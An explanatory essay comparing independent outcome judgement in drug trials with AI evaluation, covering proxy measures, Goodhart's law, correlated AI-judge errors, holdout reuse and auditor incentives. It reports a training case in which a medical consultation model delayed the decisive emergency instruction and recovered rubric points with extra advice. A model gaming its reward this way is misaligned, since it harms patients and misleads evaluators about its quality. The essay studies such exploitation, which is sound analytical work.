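# Independent judgement of outcomes in medicine and in AI evaluation

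## Who chooses the measure, who works to improve it and who judges the result

Independent judgement of outcomes is the practice of leaving the decision on whether a product worked to people who did not develop it. Before a company may sell a new drug, several groups with different employers and different knowledge of the data each handle part of the decision on whether patients got better. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) usually chooses how to score its own model, trains it to score well and reports the scores. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and think outsiders are right to be sceptical of it. Whether the medical arrangement yields more honest results, and which part of it is responsible if so, are empirical questions.

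A proxy measure stands in for the result that matters, called the true outcome, because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to measure. In a six-month drug trial, for example, few patients will have heart attacks, so the trial can measure cholesterol as a proxy for them. In software development, the number of automatic tests a program passes is a proxy for whether it works. A developer can count the passed tests within seconds, but users may need months to find out whether the program works.

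Exploitation means raising the proxy measure without a matching gain in the true outcome, whether or not anyone intends it. A company exploits its measure if it quietly drops test cases that would lower its score. An honest team does too if it tries forty versions of a system and keeps the one that scored highest because of a flaw in the scoring.

A well-designed experiment can still measure a proxy instead of the outcome that matters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of patient summaries that a language model writes for doctors. A randomised trial, which assigns the tool by chance, can show that the summaries save documentation time. The time saved does not show whether the summaries preserve the clinical meaning, and someone with medical knowledge has to choose a measure for that.

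### One drug trial

Suppose a company hopes its drug will prevent heart attacks. As the trial's sponsor, the company writes the protocol, which sets out in advance how the trial will run. The protocol names the endpoint, the measured result that determines whether the trial succeeds, such as the number of patients who have a heart attack within three years. The sponsor also picks the doctors who will run the trial at each hospital. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of the international standard for drug trials, assigns that task to the sponsor.

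In a clinical trial, the doctors at each hospital, called site investigators, report events as they happen. If a patient has chest pain and a slightly abnormal blood test, the investigator has to decide whether this was a heart attack. Investigators at two hundred hospitals will not all judge such cases the same way. If they know which patients got the drug, their hopes for it can also influence their decisions.

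For this reason the sponsor may set up an adjudication committee, a panel of experts that classifies the reported events. Adjudication means deciding from the record of a case whether the case meets a definition written beforehand. The aim is to harmonise and standardise assessment across a trial, according to *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. The European Medicines Agency wants such committees to work blinded as a rule, even when everybody else in the trial knows the treatments. Blinding means preventing a judge from knowing which treatment, model or developer a case belongs to.

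A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, watches the results accumulate in each treatment group of a trial. It can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial early, but the sponsor decides. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), this committee is generally the only oversight group with access to accumulating unblinded data on both safety and benefit. Because of that access, the FDA does not want committee members to adjudicate endpoints.

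At the end, a regulator examines the data and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The United States made this step mandatory only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937.

The European Medicines Agency lets the sponsor decide whether to set up either committee. US rules require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness. A company that wants to sell the drug cannot, however, avoid being judged by the regulator.

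An outcome validator is the person or body that decides whether the true outcome occurred. In the heart-attack trial, the adjudication committee comes closest to this role, but it applies a definition that the sponsor wrote. If the sponsor had chosen a cholesterol reading as the endpoint, the committee could have confirmed every reading correctly without learning anything about heart attacks. The regulator is responsible for objecting to the endpoint itself.

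### One AI model

Suppose a company trains a language model to write software and answer medical questions. The company first defines a reward, a number that a computer calculates for each of the model's outputs. Training then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters so that outputs with a high reward become more likely.

When a model writes software, the reward can come from automatic tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical equivalent, in which a fixed rule can check the arithmetic of a drug dose.

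No such rule exists for judging a paragraph of medical advice, so developers use substitutes. One is a reward model, a second learned model that scores the first model's outputs and supplies the signal for training. Typically, the developer shows people pairs of answers, records which they prefer and trains the reward model to predict their preferences. Another substitute is a model grader, or AI judge, which is a language model that marks each answer against written criteria. In AI evaluation, a grader is whatever scores the outputs, whether a program, a model or a person.

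After training, the same developer builds or picks the evaluations, runs the graders on the finished model, publishes the scores in a document often called a system card and decides whether to release the model. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, sometimes test the system or check the developer's claims about it. A few may work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with nearly the same access as an employee. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, participation was voluntary and most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

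The parallel with medicine tends to hide the fact that a model changes in response to its score, whereas the molecule in a drug trial stays the same whatever the committee decides about the patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge whose scores are used to select or train a system has become part of the intervention it was built to measure. They argue that this happens even without training, when a team compares several versions and keeps the one that scores best.

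Their main example is a hypothetical AI scribe, a system that drafts the notes of a doctor's visit. The scribe leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. The judge's criteria do not cover follow-up instructions, so the note passes. If the team keeps the version of the scribe that scores highest, the omission may persist or spread. A test of eight designs of AI judge also found that they had trouble with omissions. The judges were good at spotting added or changed facts, but when a fact was missing, they did little better than chance at identifying the complete version of the note.

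The study also reports a case from actual training, in which a medical consultation model was rewarded by adding up points from a list of criteria. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the lost points with extra advice. Judged on physicians' criteria held back from training, its answers were less appropriate after training than before. The model exploited the reward in the exact sense of the term, without anyone needing to intend it. The study did not measure harm to patients.

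### The roles side by side

The table compares a drug trial with ordinary practice for a general-purpose AI model. The last column marks which roles the AI developer performs and which are empty, meaning no outside body has a standing duty to perform them.

| Role | Drug trial | AI model | Holder in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the measure | Sponsor, in a protocol written beforehand | Developer defines the reward and picks the evaluations | Developer |
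| Works to improve the result | Sponsor develops the drug before the trial | Developer trains the model against the reward | Developer |
| Reports what happened | Site investigators | Developer's software runs the model and logs its outputs | Developer |
| Classifies each case | Adjudication committee, usually blinded | Graders that the developer builds or selects | Developer |
| Watches results accumulate and can recommend stopping | Data monitoring committee | Developer's own staff | Empty |
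| Asks whether the measure stands for a real benefit | Regulator | Outside researchers, if they choose to | Empty |
| Decides on sale or release | Regulator | Developer | Developer |
| Writes up the result | Sponsor | Developer | Developer |

A drug's sponsor chooses the endpoint, develops the drug and writes the report, just as an AI developer does the equivalent for its model. The two fields differ in the middle rows of the table and in who decides whether the product can be sold. In medicine, hospital doctors, committees and a regulator do this work, which an AI company does for itself.

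The sponsor of a clinical trial also has to commit to an endpoint before it sees the results, which limits its freedom even when no outsider is involved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who run a trial of an AI tool fix a single primary outcome before the experiment begins.

### Organisation, money and information

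A judge can be independent of the developer in three separate ways. Independence of organisation means that someone other than the developer employs and directs the judge. Independence of money means that the judge's income does not depend on pleasing the developer. Independence of information depends on what the judge knows. An adjudicator who cannot tell which patients got the drug cannot favour it, even if the developer employs them. In real trials a judge may have one kind of independence without the others, though people often speak as if the three always went together.

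Many trials have a steering committee, which handles matters such as slow recruitment and usually includes people from the sponsor. A sponsor's employees can be blinded, and the FDA wants the committee always blinded to the outcomes in each arm. Von Lewinski, Selvanayagam and colleagues describe a company trial in patients recovering from a heart attack in *Protocol for a phase 2, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, safety and efficacy study*. Two of the eight members of the trial's steering committee are employees of the sponsor, while its safety board is independent of the sponsor.

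An outside firm can be both unblinded and paid by the sponsor. Sponsors hire contract research organisations to run parts of their trials, and such a firm may manage the group that compares side effects between the trial's arms. The group's reviewers see who got which treatment. The FDA accepts this as long as the reviewers stay separate from the people who conduct the trial and do not see the effectiveness data.

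*A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes a committee that oversaw drug safety studies for four companies. The companies wanted members independent of all four but had trouble finding them, because each company had worked for years with the leading experts in the same field. The companies still paid the members they found, with honoraria routed through a contract research organisation. The FDA allows payment for committee work but wants members to have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor.

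Trialists do not agree on which kind of independence matters most. The neoGASTRIC trial, whose protocol is *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care* (2026), tests whether nurses need to keep measuring the stomach contents of premature babies. The staff at the cot cannot be blinded, so a blinded committee judges the important outcomes, including a dangerous bowel disease. Because the committee members are blinded, the organisers do not require them to be independent, and all of them are co-applicants on the trial. The older guide *Conducting a clinical study* (2007) recommends blinding the committee wherever possible and relying on its independence to prevent bias where blinding is not feasible. Each treats one protection as an adequate replacement for the other, an assumption that evidence could in principle test.

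The expert panel in *Exploring the role and function of trial steering committees* defined independence as freedom from *perceived* influence by the investigators, the funder or the sponsor. The panel thought independent members should not come from the sponsor's institution, but that it might be too strict to exclude everyone from an investigator's or a recruiting hospital's institution.

In AI, evaluators may depend on a company for access to its models as well as for fees. The guidelines for randomised trials of AI count free access to a company's models as support that researchers must disclose, and must specifically flag if the company's product is under evaluation. Brundage and colleagues add that paying an auditor the same fee whatever the findings is not enough, because the auditor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access to the model, depends on a favourable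 report. They also do not regard a company's internal audit team as independent, even when it has some distance from the product teams.

AI evaluations can be blinded. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which systems had produced them. The answers appeared in random order and in an identical display. The researchers moved answers with citations into a secondary analysis because the way a system cites sources might reveal its maker.

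But a judge also needs information. An adjudicator should be blinded to the treatment but should see the full record of the case. The FDA describes a standing tension between making a committee as independent as possible and making sure it understands the trial. An outside evaluator of AI with only public access is in the opposite position to the adjudicator, because they know whose model they are testing but very little about how the developer trained it.

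### What the evidence has to answer

The question is whether a measure is exploited less when the people who design and pursue it do not judge the outcome, and if so, which kind of independence is responsible. Answering it requires evidence that compares what happened with and without this separation, not just evidence that a separate judge exists or that the public trusts one.

Some medical trials allow an unusually direct comparison of assessors because hospital staff and a committee both classified the same kind of event. For each set of assessors, researchers calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds of the event among treated patients divided by the odds among the other patients. They then divide the hospital staff's odds ratio by the committee's. The resulting ratio of odds ratios equals 1 when both groups find the same treatment effect. In Cochrane's convention, a value below 1 means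 the hospital staff found the larger benefit.

A ratio of 1 can mean that the hospital staff judged fairly and the committee had nothing to correct, or that both erred in the same direction on the same cases, which is called correlated error. Agreement between a developer's grader and an outsider's is ambiguous in the same way, since Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that AI judges from different model families may still share errors.

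## What theory says a separate judge can and cannot correct

A separate judge can correct a developer's mistakes only where the judge does not make the same ones. Simple arithmetic gives the size of this effect. It also shows that the judge must see the cases the developer missed, and that the developer must not learn too much from the judge's verdicts. The judge's incentive to be accurate is a separate question, which economists have studied mostly in financial auditing.

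### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and wants to release the best one. Each version has a true value, which nobody can observe, and a score equal to the true value plus an error. True values and errors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer picks the version with the highest score.

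The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.77, and a developer who honestly reports 3.55 overstates it by a factor of about two.

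Now an outside judge scores the winner again. If this judge's errors are unrelated to the developer's, they average out to 0, and the judge reports 1.77 on average. If the two sets of errors correlate at 0.8, the judge repeats 80% of the developer's error on average and reports 1.77 + 0.8 × 1.77 = 3.19. So 80% of the inflation remains, even if the judge works for another organisation and takes no money from the developer.

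Even a judge with fully independent errors corrects only the winner's reported value and doesn't change which version the developer picked. That version's true value is still 1.77, whereas a developer who could see the true values would have picked one with a value of 2.51.

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018. The model above is the regressional kind, in which the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated.

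In the causal kind, the proxy correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. A separate judge who also favours long answers will not notice that quality has failed to improve.

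The extremal kind arises when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old correlation no longer holds. In the adversarial kind, the system being trained manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left that case out because the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of value and error and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the effect becomes strong, and among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

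A separate judge is most useful when the developer's errors are rare and huge, provided the judge does not share them. Suppose a bug in the developer's scorer adds 10 points to exactly one of the 100 versions. That version will almost certainly win with a score of about 10, but on average it is worth 0, the same as a version picked at random. An outside judge whose scorer does not have the bug will report about 0.

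### How independent AI judges are

AI judges from different companies share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers in cases with a known right choice. Three of the judges were GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Grok 4.5 from xAI. On 400 pairs, these three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In the selection model, that correlation would leave 56% of the inflation in place. The comparison is loose because the study measured right and wrong votes rather than scores on a scale.

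A standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three judges this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Adding more judges can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were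 wrong on 9% of the items.

Both results probably overstate how often the judges were wrong together. People disagree on many of Kohli's items, so a shared "error" may be a defensible reading, although adjusting for that disagreement explained at most about a third of the shortfall. A mistake in Hossain and colleagues' answer key would count against all three accurate judges at once. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to know why the errors correlate.

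Using judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three versions of Google's Gemini. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download). But a useful second judge must also be accurate, and the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

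### Events that nobody reports

The selection model treats every score as a noisy number. But the judge in a drug trial mostly decides whether something happened, and errors in those decisions can differ between the two groups of patients.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug that does nothing, 1,000 take a placebo, and 100 in each group have a heart attack. The risk ratio, which is the risk in the drug group divided by the risk in the placebo group, is 1.

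Suppose a trial tests a useless drug, and 100 people in each of two equal groups have a heart attack. The hospital doctors know who took the drug and hope that it works. They dismiss 20 heart attacks in the treated group as something else and report all 100 in the placebo group. The risk ratio becomes 80/100 = 0.80, so the drug appears to prevent a fifth of heart attacks. Blinded assessors may be no better at diagnosis, but if they miss 20 heart attacks in one group, they will miss about as many in the other, and the risk ratio will be about 80/80 = 1.

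| Who counts the heart attacks | Drug | Placebo | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect observer | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Unblinded hospital doctors | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Blinded assessors who see every patient | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Blinded committee that sees only reported events | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |

The committee in the last row makes no mistakes, but it confirms only 180 of the 200 genuine heart attacks because it never hears of the other 20. It could have corrected the opposite bias. If the doctors had reported 20 false heart attacks in the placebo group, the committee would have rejected them. An outside evaluator of an AI model who reviews only the conversations that the developer's own monitoring flagged is in the same position.

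Blinding removes the bias here regardless of who employs the assessors, so blinding the hospital doctors would have worked just as well. A committee should therefore make little difference in trials where the hospitals are already blinded, and more in trials where they are not. Real trials can test this prediction.

Blinded assessors also make errors, which shrink the measured effect of a treatment. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) assumes that assessors make errors at the same rate in both groups. The measured difference between the groups then equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − φ − θ, where φ is the share of non-events wrongly counted as events and θ is the share of events missed. If a drug improves the outcome by 20 percentage points and both error rates are 15%, the trial will show 14 points. If the drug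 does nothing, the trial will still show 0 on average. These errors are therefore less worrying when a company wants to show a benefit than when a trial is looking for harm, which they can hide.

We can use the formula to estimate the effect of sending a committee only the suspected events. Suppose a central assessor wrongly reports 5% of non-events as events and misses 5% of events, while the hospital wrongly reports 10% of non-events and misses 20% of events, and their errors are independent.

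- If the central assessor judges every patient, a true difference of 20 points appears as 20 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 18 points.
- If the hospital judges alone, it appears as 20 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 14 points.
- If the central assessor sees only what the hospital reports, a false event has to get past both, which happens 0.5% of the time. But a real event is lost if either misses it, which happens 24% of the time. The difference appears as 20 × (1 − 0.005 − 0.24) = 15.1 points.

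When hospitals send the central assessor only the cases where they think an event occurred, most of what the assessor could have contributed is lost. Kahan and colleagues find this practice contradictory because it relies on hospitals to recognise that nothing happened but not to recognise that something did. They suggest that hospitals send every case except those they can definitely rule out.

Kahan and colleagues also simulated trials of 1,000 patients to see how many assessors are worth using. With perfect judgement, the trials would have detected the drug's effect 80% of the time. With one assessor who was wrong 20% of the time, they detected it only about 40% of the time. A majority vote of three assessors raised this to 55.9% when their verdicts were nearly independent (a correlation of 0.10). At a correlation of 0.90, the two extra assessors added only 0.1 percentage points. Published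 correlations are often above 0.50, so Kahan and colleagues see little reason to use more than three assessors.

The simulations support two less obvious pieces of practical advice. When nobody knows whether hospital or central assessors are more accurate, using one hospital assessor and two central ones works well across a wide range of situations. And a committee that discusses each case as a group may do worse than members who vote separately, if everyone follows one dominant member. Discussion has to improve accuracy by enough to make up for the lost independence. None of the simulations covers unblinded hospital assessors, whose error rates would differ between treatment groups, so they don't show how much bias a committee would remove in that situation.

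### When the developer learns from the judge

In the example of the 100 versions of a model, suppose that the outside judge's errors are fully independent. The developer finds the outside scores useful and starts picking the version with the best average of both scores. The winner's true value rises from 1.77 to 2.05, so the product has improved, but the outside judge's score for the winner rises from 1.77 to 3.07. The judge used to be right on average and now overstates the winner's value by about 1.02. The developer has no third score to reveal this overstatement, which arises because it is now selecting for the judge's errors as well.

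Reusing held-out data is a long-standing problem in machine learning. Researchers usually split their data in two, train a system on one part and test it on the rest, called the holdout set. The holdout works as an outcome validator because the system has had no contact with it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that researchers rarely use a holdout only once. They look at the result, change something and test again, which makes the system depend on the holdout too.

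The experiment uses 20,000 records of pure noise. Each record has 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no model can be expected to predict the labels correctly more than half the time. An analyst trains on half of the records and uses the other half to check which attributes are really related to the label. She keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both halves and exceeds a minimum size in each.

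By luck alone, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass this check. Each is very slightly related to the holdout labels, because those labels helped to choose it. When the analyst combines 500 of them, the resulting classifier scores over 63% on both the training data and the holdout, but 50% on fresh data. Agreement between the two halves would normally be good evidence that a result is real, but here the checking itself produced the agreement.

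The damage depends on how much the analyst learns from each check. Suppose any analysis fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the holdout by luck. After ten pass-or-fail verdicts, the analyst could have seen any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of results and could choose a different next analysis for each. The chance that the next analysis passes by luck may then be as high as about one in a thousand. After twenty verdicts the guarantee is worthless, since 2²⁰ is more than a million. These are worst cases, but they show why detailed feedback is more dangerous than a pass-or-fail verdict, since each check then has more possible results.

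Dwork and colleagues built a method called Thresholdout on this idea. The analyst never sees the holdout and can only submit questions about it, such as how accurate a classifier is on it.

1. The program calculates the answer on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
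4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and when the researchers gave 20 attributes a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of answers that expose overfitting can grow only with roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as a serious limit and proposes a stricter design that answers only yes or no.

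The mathematics assumes that the holdout comes from the same source as the cases that matter later, and that its labels are right. If the label is a proxy, such as passing automatic tests, Thresholdout can guarantee an accurate estimate only of that proxy.

Unlike a drug company in the middle of a trial, an AI developer can change its product after every report from an outside evaluator. An evaluator who returns the full list of failed test items each time will see scores rise, and after a few rounds will not know how much of the rise reflects real improvement. But withholding the list prevents the developer from using it to fix real faults.

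### Judges who depend on the developer for income

So far we have assumed that the judge tries to be accurate. Financial auditing is the classic case where people doubt this. US law requires every publicly traded company to have outside auditors check its accounts. The auditors are supposed to act for investors, but the company hires and pays them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, stresses that the company can also fire them.

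Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that this arrangement biases auditors without making them corrupt. In a process they call moral seduction, small pressures to see things the client's way build up over years, and most auditors never notice that their conclusions have shifted. Their examples include Enron, Waste Management and WorldCom, three Arthur Andersen clients that misstated their profits by between $650 million and $9 billion. A list of scandals cannot show how common biased audits are, because nobody collects the cases in which an auditor resisted the pressure.

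The economist Linda DeAngelo set out the standard version of the incentive argument in 1981. An auditor who already knows a client's books earns more by keeping that client than by taking on a new one, so the client can pressure the auditor by threatening to leave. But an auditor who gives in risks losing other clients if the public finds out.

Suppose an auditor must be lenient to keep a client worth $1 million, and has a 5% chance of being found out and losing all its other business. If that other business is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $0.5 million, so the auditor gains by being lenient. If it is worth $100 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so the auditor does better to refuse. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

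Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested the argument that dependence on fees makes auditors lenient, using local offices of the five largest US audit firms. No client mattered much to a whole firm, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business, measured by the clients' sales. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, the larger a client was for its office, the more likely the auditors were to warn that it might not survive the year. Reynolds and Francis conclude that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the wish to keep the fee.

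Their design assumes that auditors treat small clients honestly, so it would not reveal leniency towards every client that paid them. Francis held a chair named after KPMG, one of the five firms. He sent the draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission while it was considering a ban on consulting work for audit clients.

The reputation argument also depends on auditors knowing when they are being lenient, because a penalty for dishonesty will do little to deter people who think they are being honest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's ties to an interested party swayed their judgements even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said.

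Reputation also protects against bad audits only if they eventually come to light. A bankruptcy can expose false accounts within a few years. There may be no comparable event to expose an AI evaluation that missed a fault, and the evaluator's reputation would then be a weak safeguard. We cannot tell from theory alone which incentive is stronger. The direct test is to change who chooses and pays the auditor, as researchers did with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

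## The same patients judged twice: paired comparisons within clinical trials

Some clinical trials can test independence of information directly because two sets of assessors judge the same patients. Some compare hospital doctors with committees, and others pair an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment with one who does not. If the two sets of judgements give different estimates of the treatment effect, differences in the patients or treatments cannot be the reason.

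### How a committee reaches a verdict

An adjudication committee works from a written charter that defines each type of event in advance. In a heart-failure trial, for example, the charter specifies which signs, symptoms and treatment a hospital stay must involve to count as a hospitalisation for heart failure.

Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, describe how the rest worked in a trial called POINT. Its 4,881 patients had just had a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, in which the symptoms of a stroke soon pass. Half took the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel with aspirin, and half took a placebo with aspirin. The 269 hospitals and the committee handled each suspected event as follows:

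1. The site investigator reported the event and uploaded a packet. It held redacted copies of discharge summaries, consultation notes, scan reports and laboratory values, plus a short summary that the investigator wrote.
2. The trial's software picked two adjudicators at random from the specialists for that type of event, and each classified it alone.
3. If they disagreed, a third adjudicator classified it independently.
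4. If the third agreed with neither of them, the committee's chair decided.

Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, describe other committees that discussed a case whenever two reviewers disagreed. These committees tried to reach a consensus, and the chair broke ties.

When the hospital staff in a trial know the treatments, someone also has to remove any clue to the treatment from the file, which can be difficult. In one trial, X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment, which unblinded the assessors. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) think that assessors can still be blinded in nearly all trials. They cite researchers who digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide which implant the surgeon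 had used.

Even a fully blinded committee depends on the hospital for its information. The POINT adjudicators read a summary by the investigator whose verdict they were checking, and they could not use the software to ask that investigator questions. The hospitals' reporting form also had no option for ischaemic vascular death, a category that includes fatal strokes and heart attacks, although these deaths counted towards the trial's main result. The researchers worked out afterwards which deaths the hospitals would have put in that category, and the committee and the hospitals agreed on only 58.3% of them.

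### What assessors see when they know the treatment

If a trial with blinded assessors finds a smaller benefit than a trial without them, blinding may not be the reason. The trial with blinded assessors may also be larger, lose fewer patients or hide the treatment from the patients too. Having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients removes most of these differences.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most of the outcomes required considerable judgement. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.43 to 0.96. This means the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.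 If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80 for treatment failure, unblinded ones would typically have found about 0.51. Expressed as a ratio of risks, the exaggeration was 22%.

The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about patients in both groups, but more so about those who had received the new treatment. Compared with the blinded assessors, they recorded 18% fewer failures in the control groups (563 against 686) and 35% fewer in the treatment groups (421 against 649).

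Differing verdicts on very few patients were enough to produce this bias. In the typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of patients would have made the two treatment effects equal. In a multiple sclerosis trial with a ratio of 0.81, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have been enough. Where researchers could compare verdicts patient by patient, the two sets of assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. But the agreement rate does not show whether the disagreements favour one side, so a developer who reports that an outside grader agreed with its own on most items has not ruled out a bias that matters.

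Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against relying on a blinded check of only a sample of patients to validate the unblinded assessments, because the sample will usually be too small to reveal a shift of a few per cent.

The average of 36% is uncertain. Ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and the 12 trials with the best data on how the two sets of verdicts were related gave a pooled ratio of 0.76. Every trial also had at least one difference between the two assessments besides blinding, such as a doctor examining the wound in person while the blinded assessor worked from a photograph. These differences did not clearly affect the results. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct other trials, because it probably combines results from assessors who had strong hopes for the treatment with results from neutral ones.

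They also tried to find out which trials had the most bias. The bias seemed larger for highly subjective outcomes, but the difference could have been chance, and they found no clear link between bias and how involved the assessor was in the trial. One trial, of maggots as a treatment for leg ulcers, showed no bias. Its unblinded assessors had to agree on each verdict, but one trial is not enough to show that this was the reason.

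Studies of other types of outcome found bias in the same direction. Medical Xpress' *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (2013) covers a review of 24 trials in which assessors scored patients on a scale. The review, by Hróbjartsson and other Danish and French researchers, found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68% on average. This percentage is based on differences in scores, so it is not comparable with the 36% for odds ratios.

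The evidence on how long patients went before an event is less clear. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) compares hazard ratios, which are similar to risk ratios but account for when each event happened. Across 11 trials with subjective outcomes, the unblinded hazard ratio divided by the blinded one was 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), which is compatible with no bias.

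Four of those trials compared an oral drug for an eye infection with the same drug given intravenously. The unblinded assessors tended to favour the older, intravenous version, with a ratio of 1.33 (interval 0.98 to 1.82). In the other seven trials they favoured the new treatment, with a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). The review's headline figure of 27% exaggeration comes from those seven trials and leaves out the eye trials. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, since observers may well expect an infusion to work better than a pill. Assessors who know the treatment can be influenced by their expectations, which do not always favour the new treatment.

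By 2024, researchers looking for such evidence had found 66 trials with 9,451 patients, including some that randomly assigned patients to blinded or unblinded assessment. The 43 trials with usable results gave a ratio of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92). Among those with industry funding, it was 0.57 (0.37 to 0.88). Perhaps industry funding adds to the bias, but industry-funded trials also differ from others in many ways that could explain the lower ratio.

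### A much larger study that found no bias

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared different trials and reached a different result. The study, known as MetaBLIND, used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials that address the same question, with 1,153 trials in all. The researchers compared the trials with and without blinding within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences. For subjective outcomes judged by an observer, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). More subjective outcomes did not clearly show more bias.

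Hróbjartsson is an author of both studies, so this is not a dispute between rival groups. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that blinding may matter less than most trialists believe, or that their comparison may have missed a real effect because the blinded and unblinded trials differed in other ways. They adjusted for several of these differences, such as trial size and missing patients, but only one at a time.

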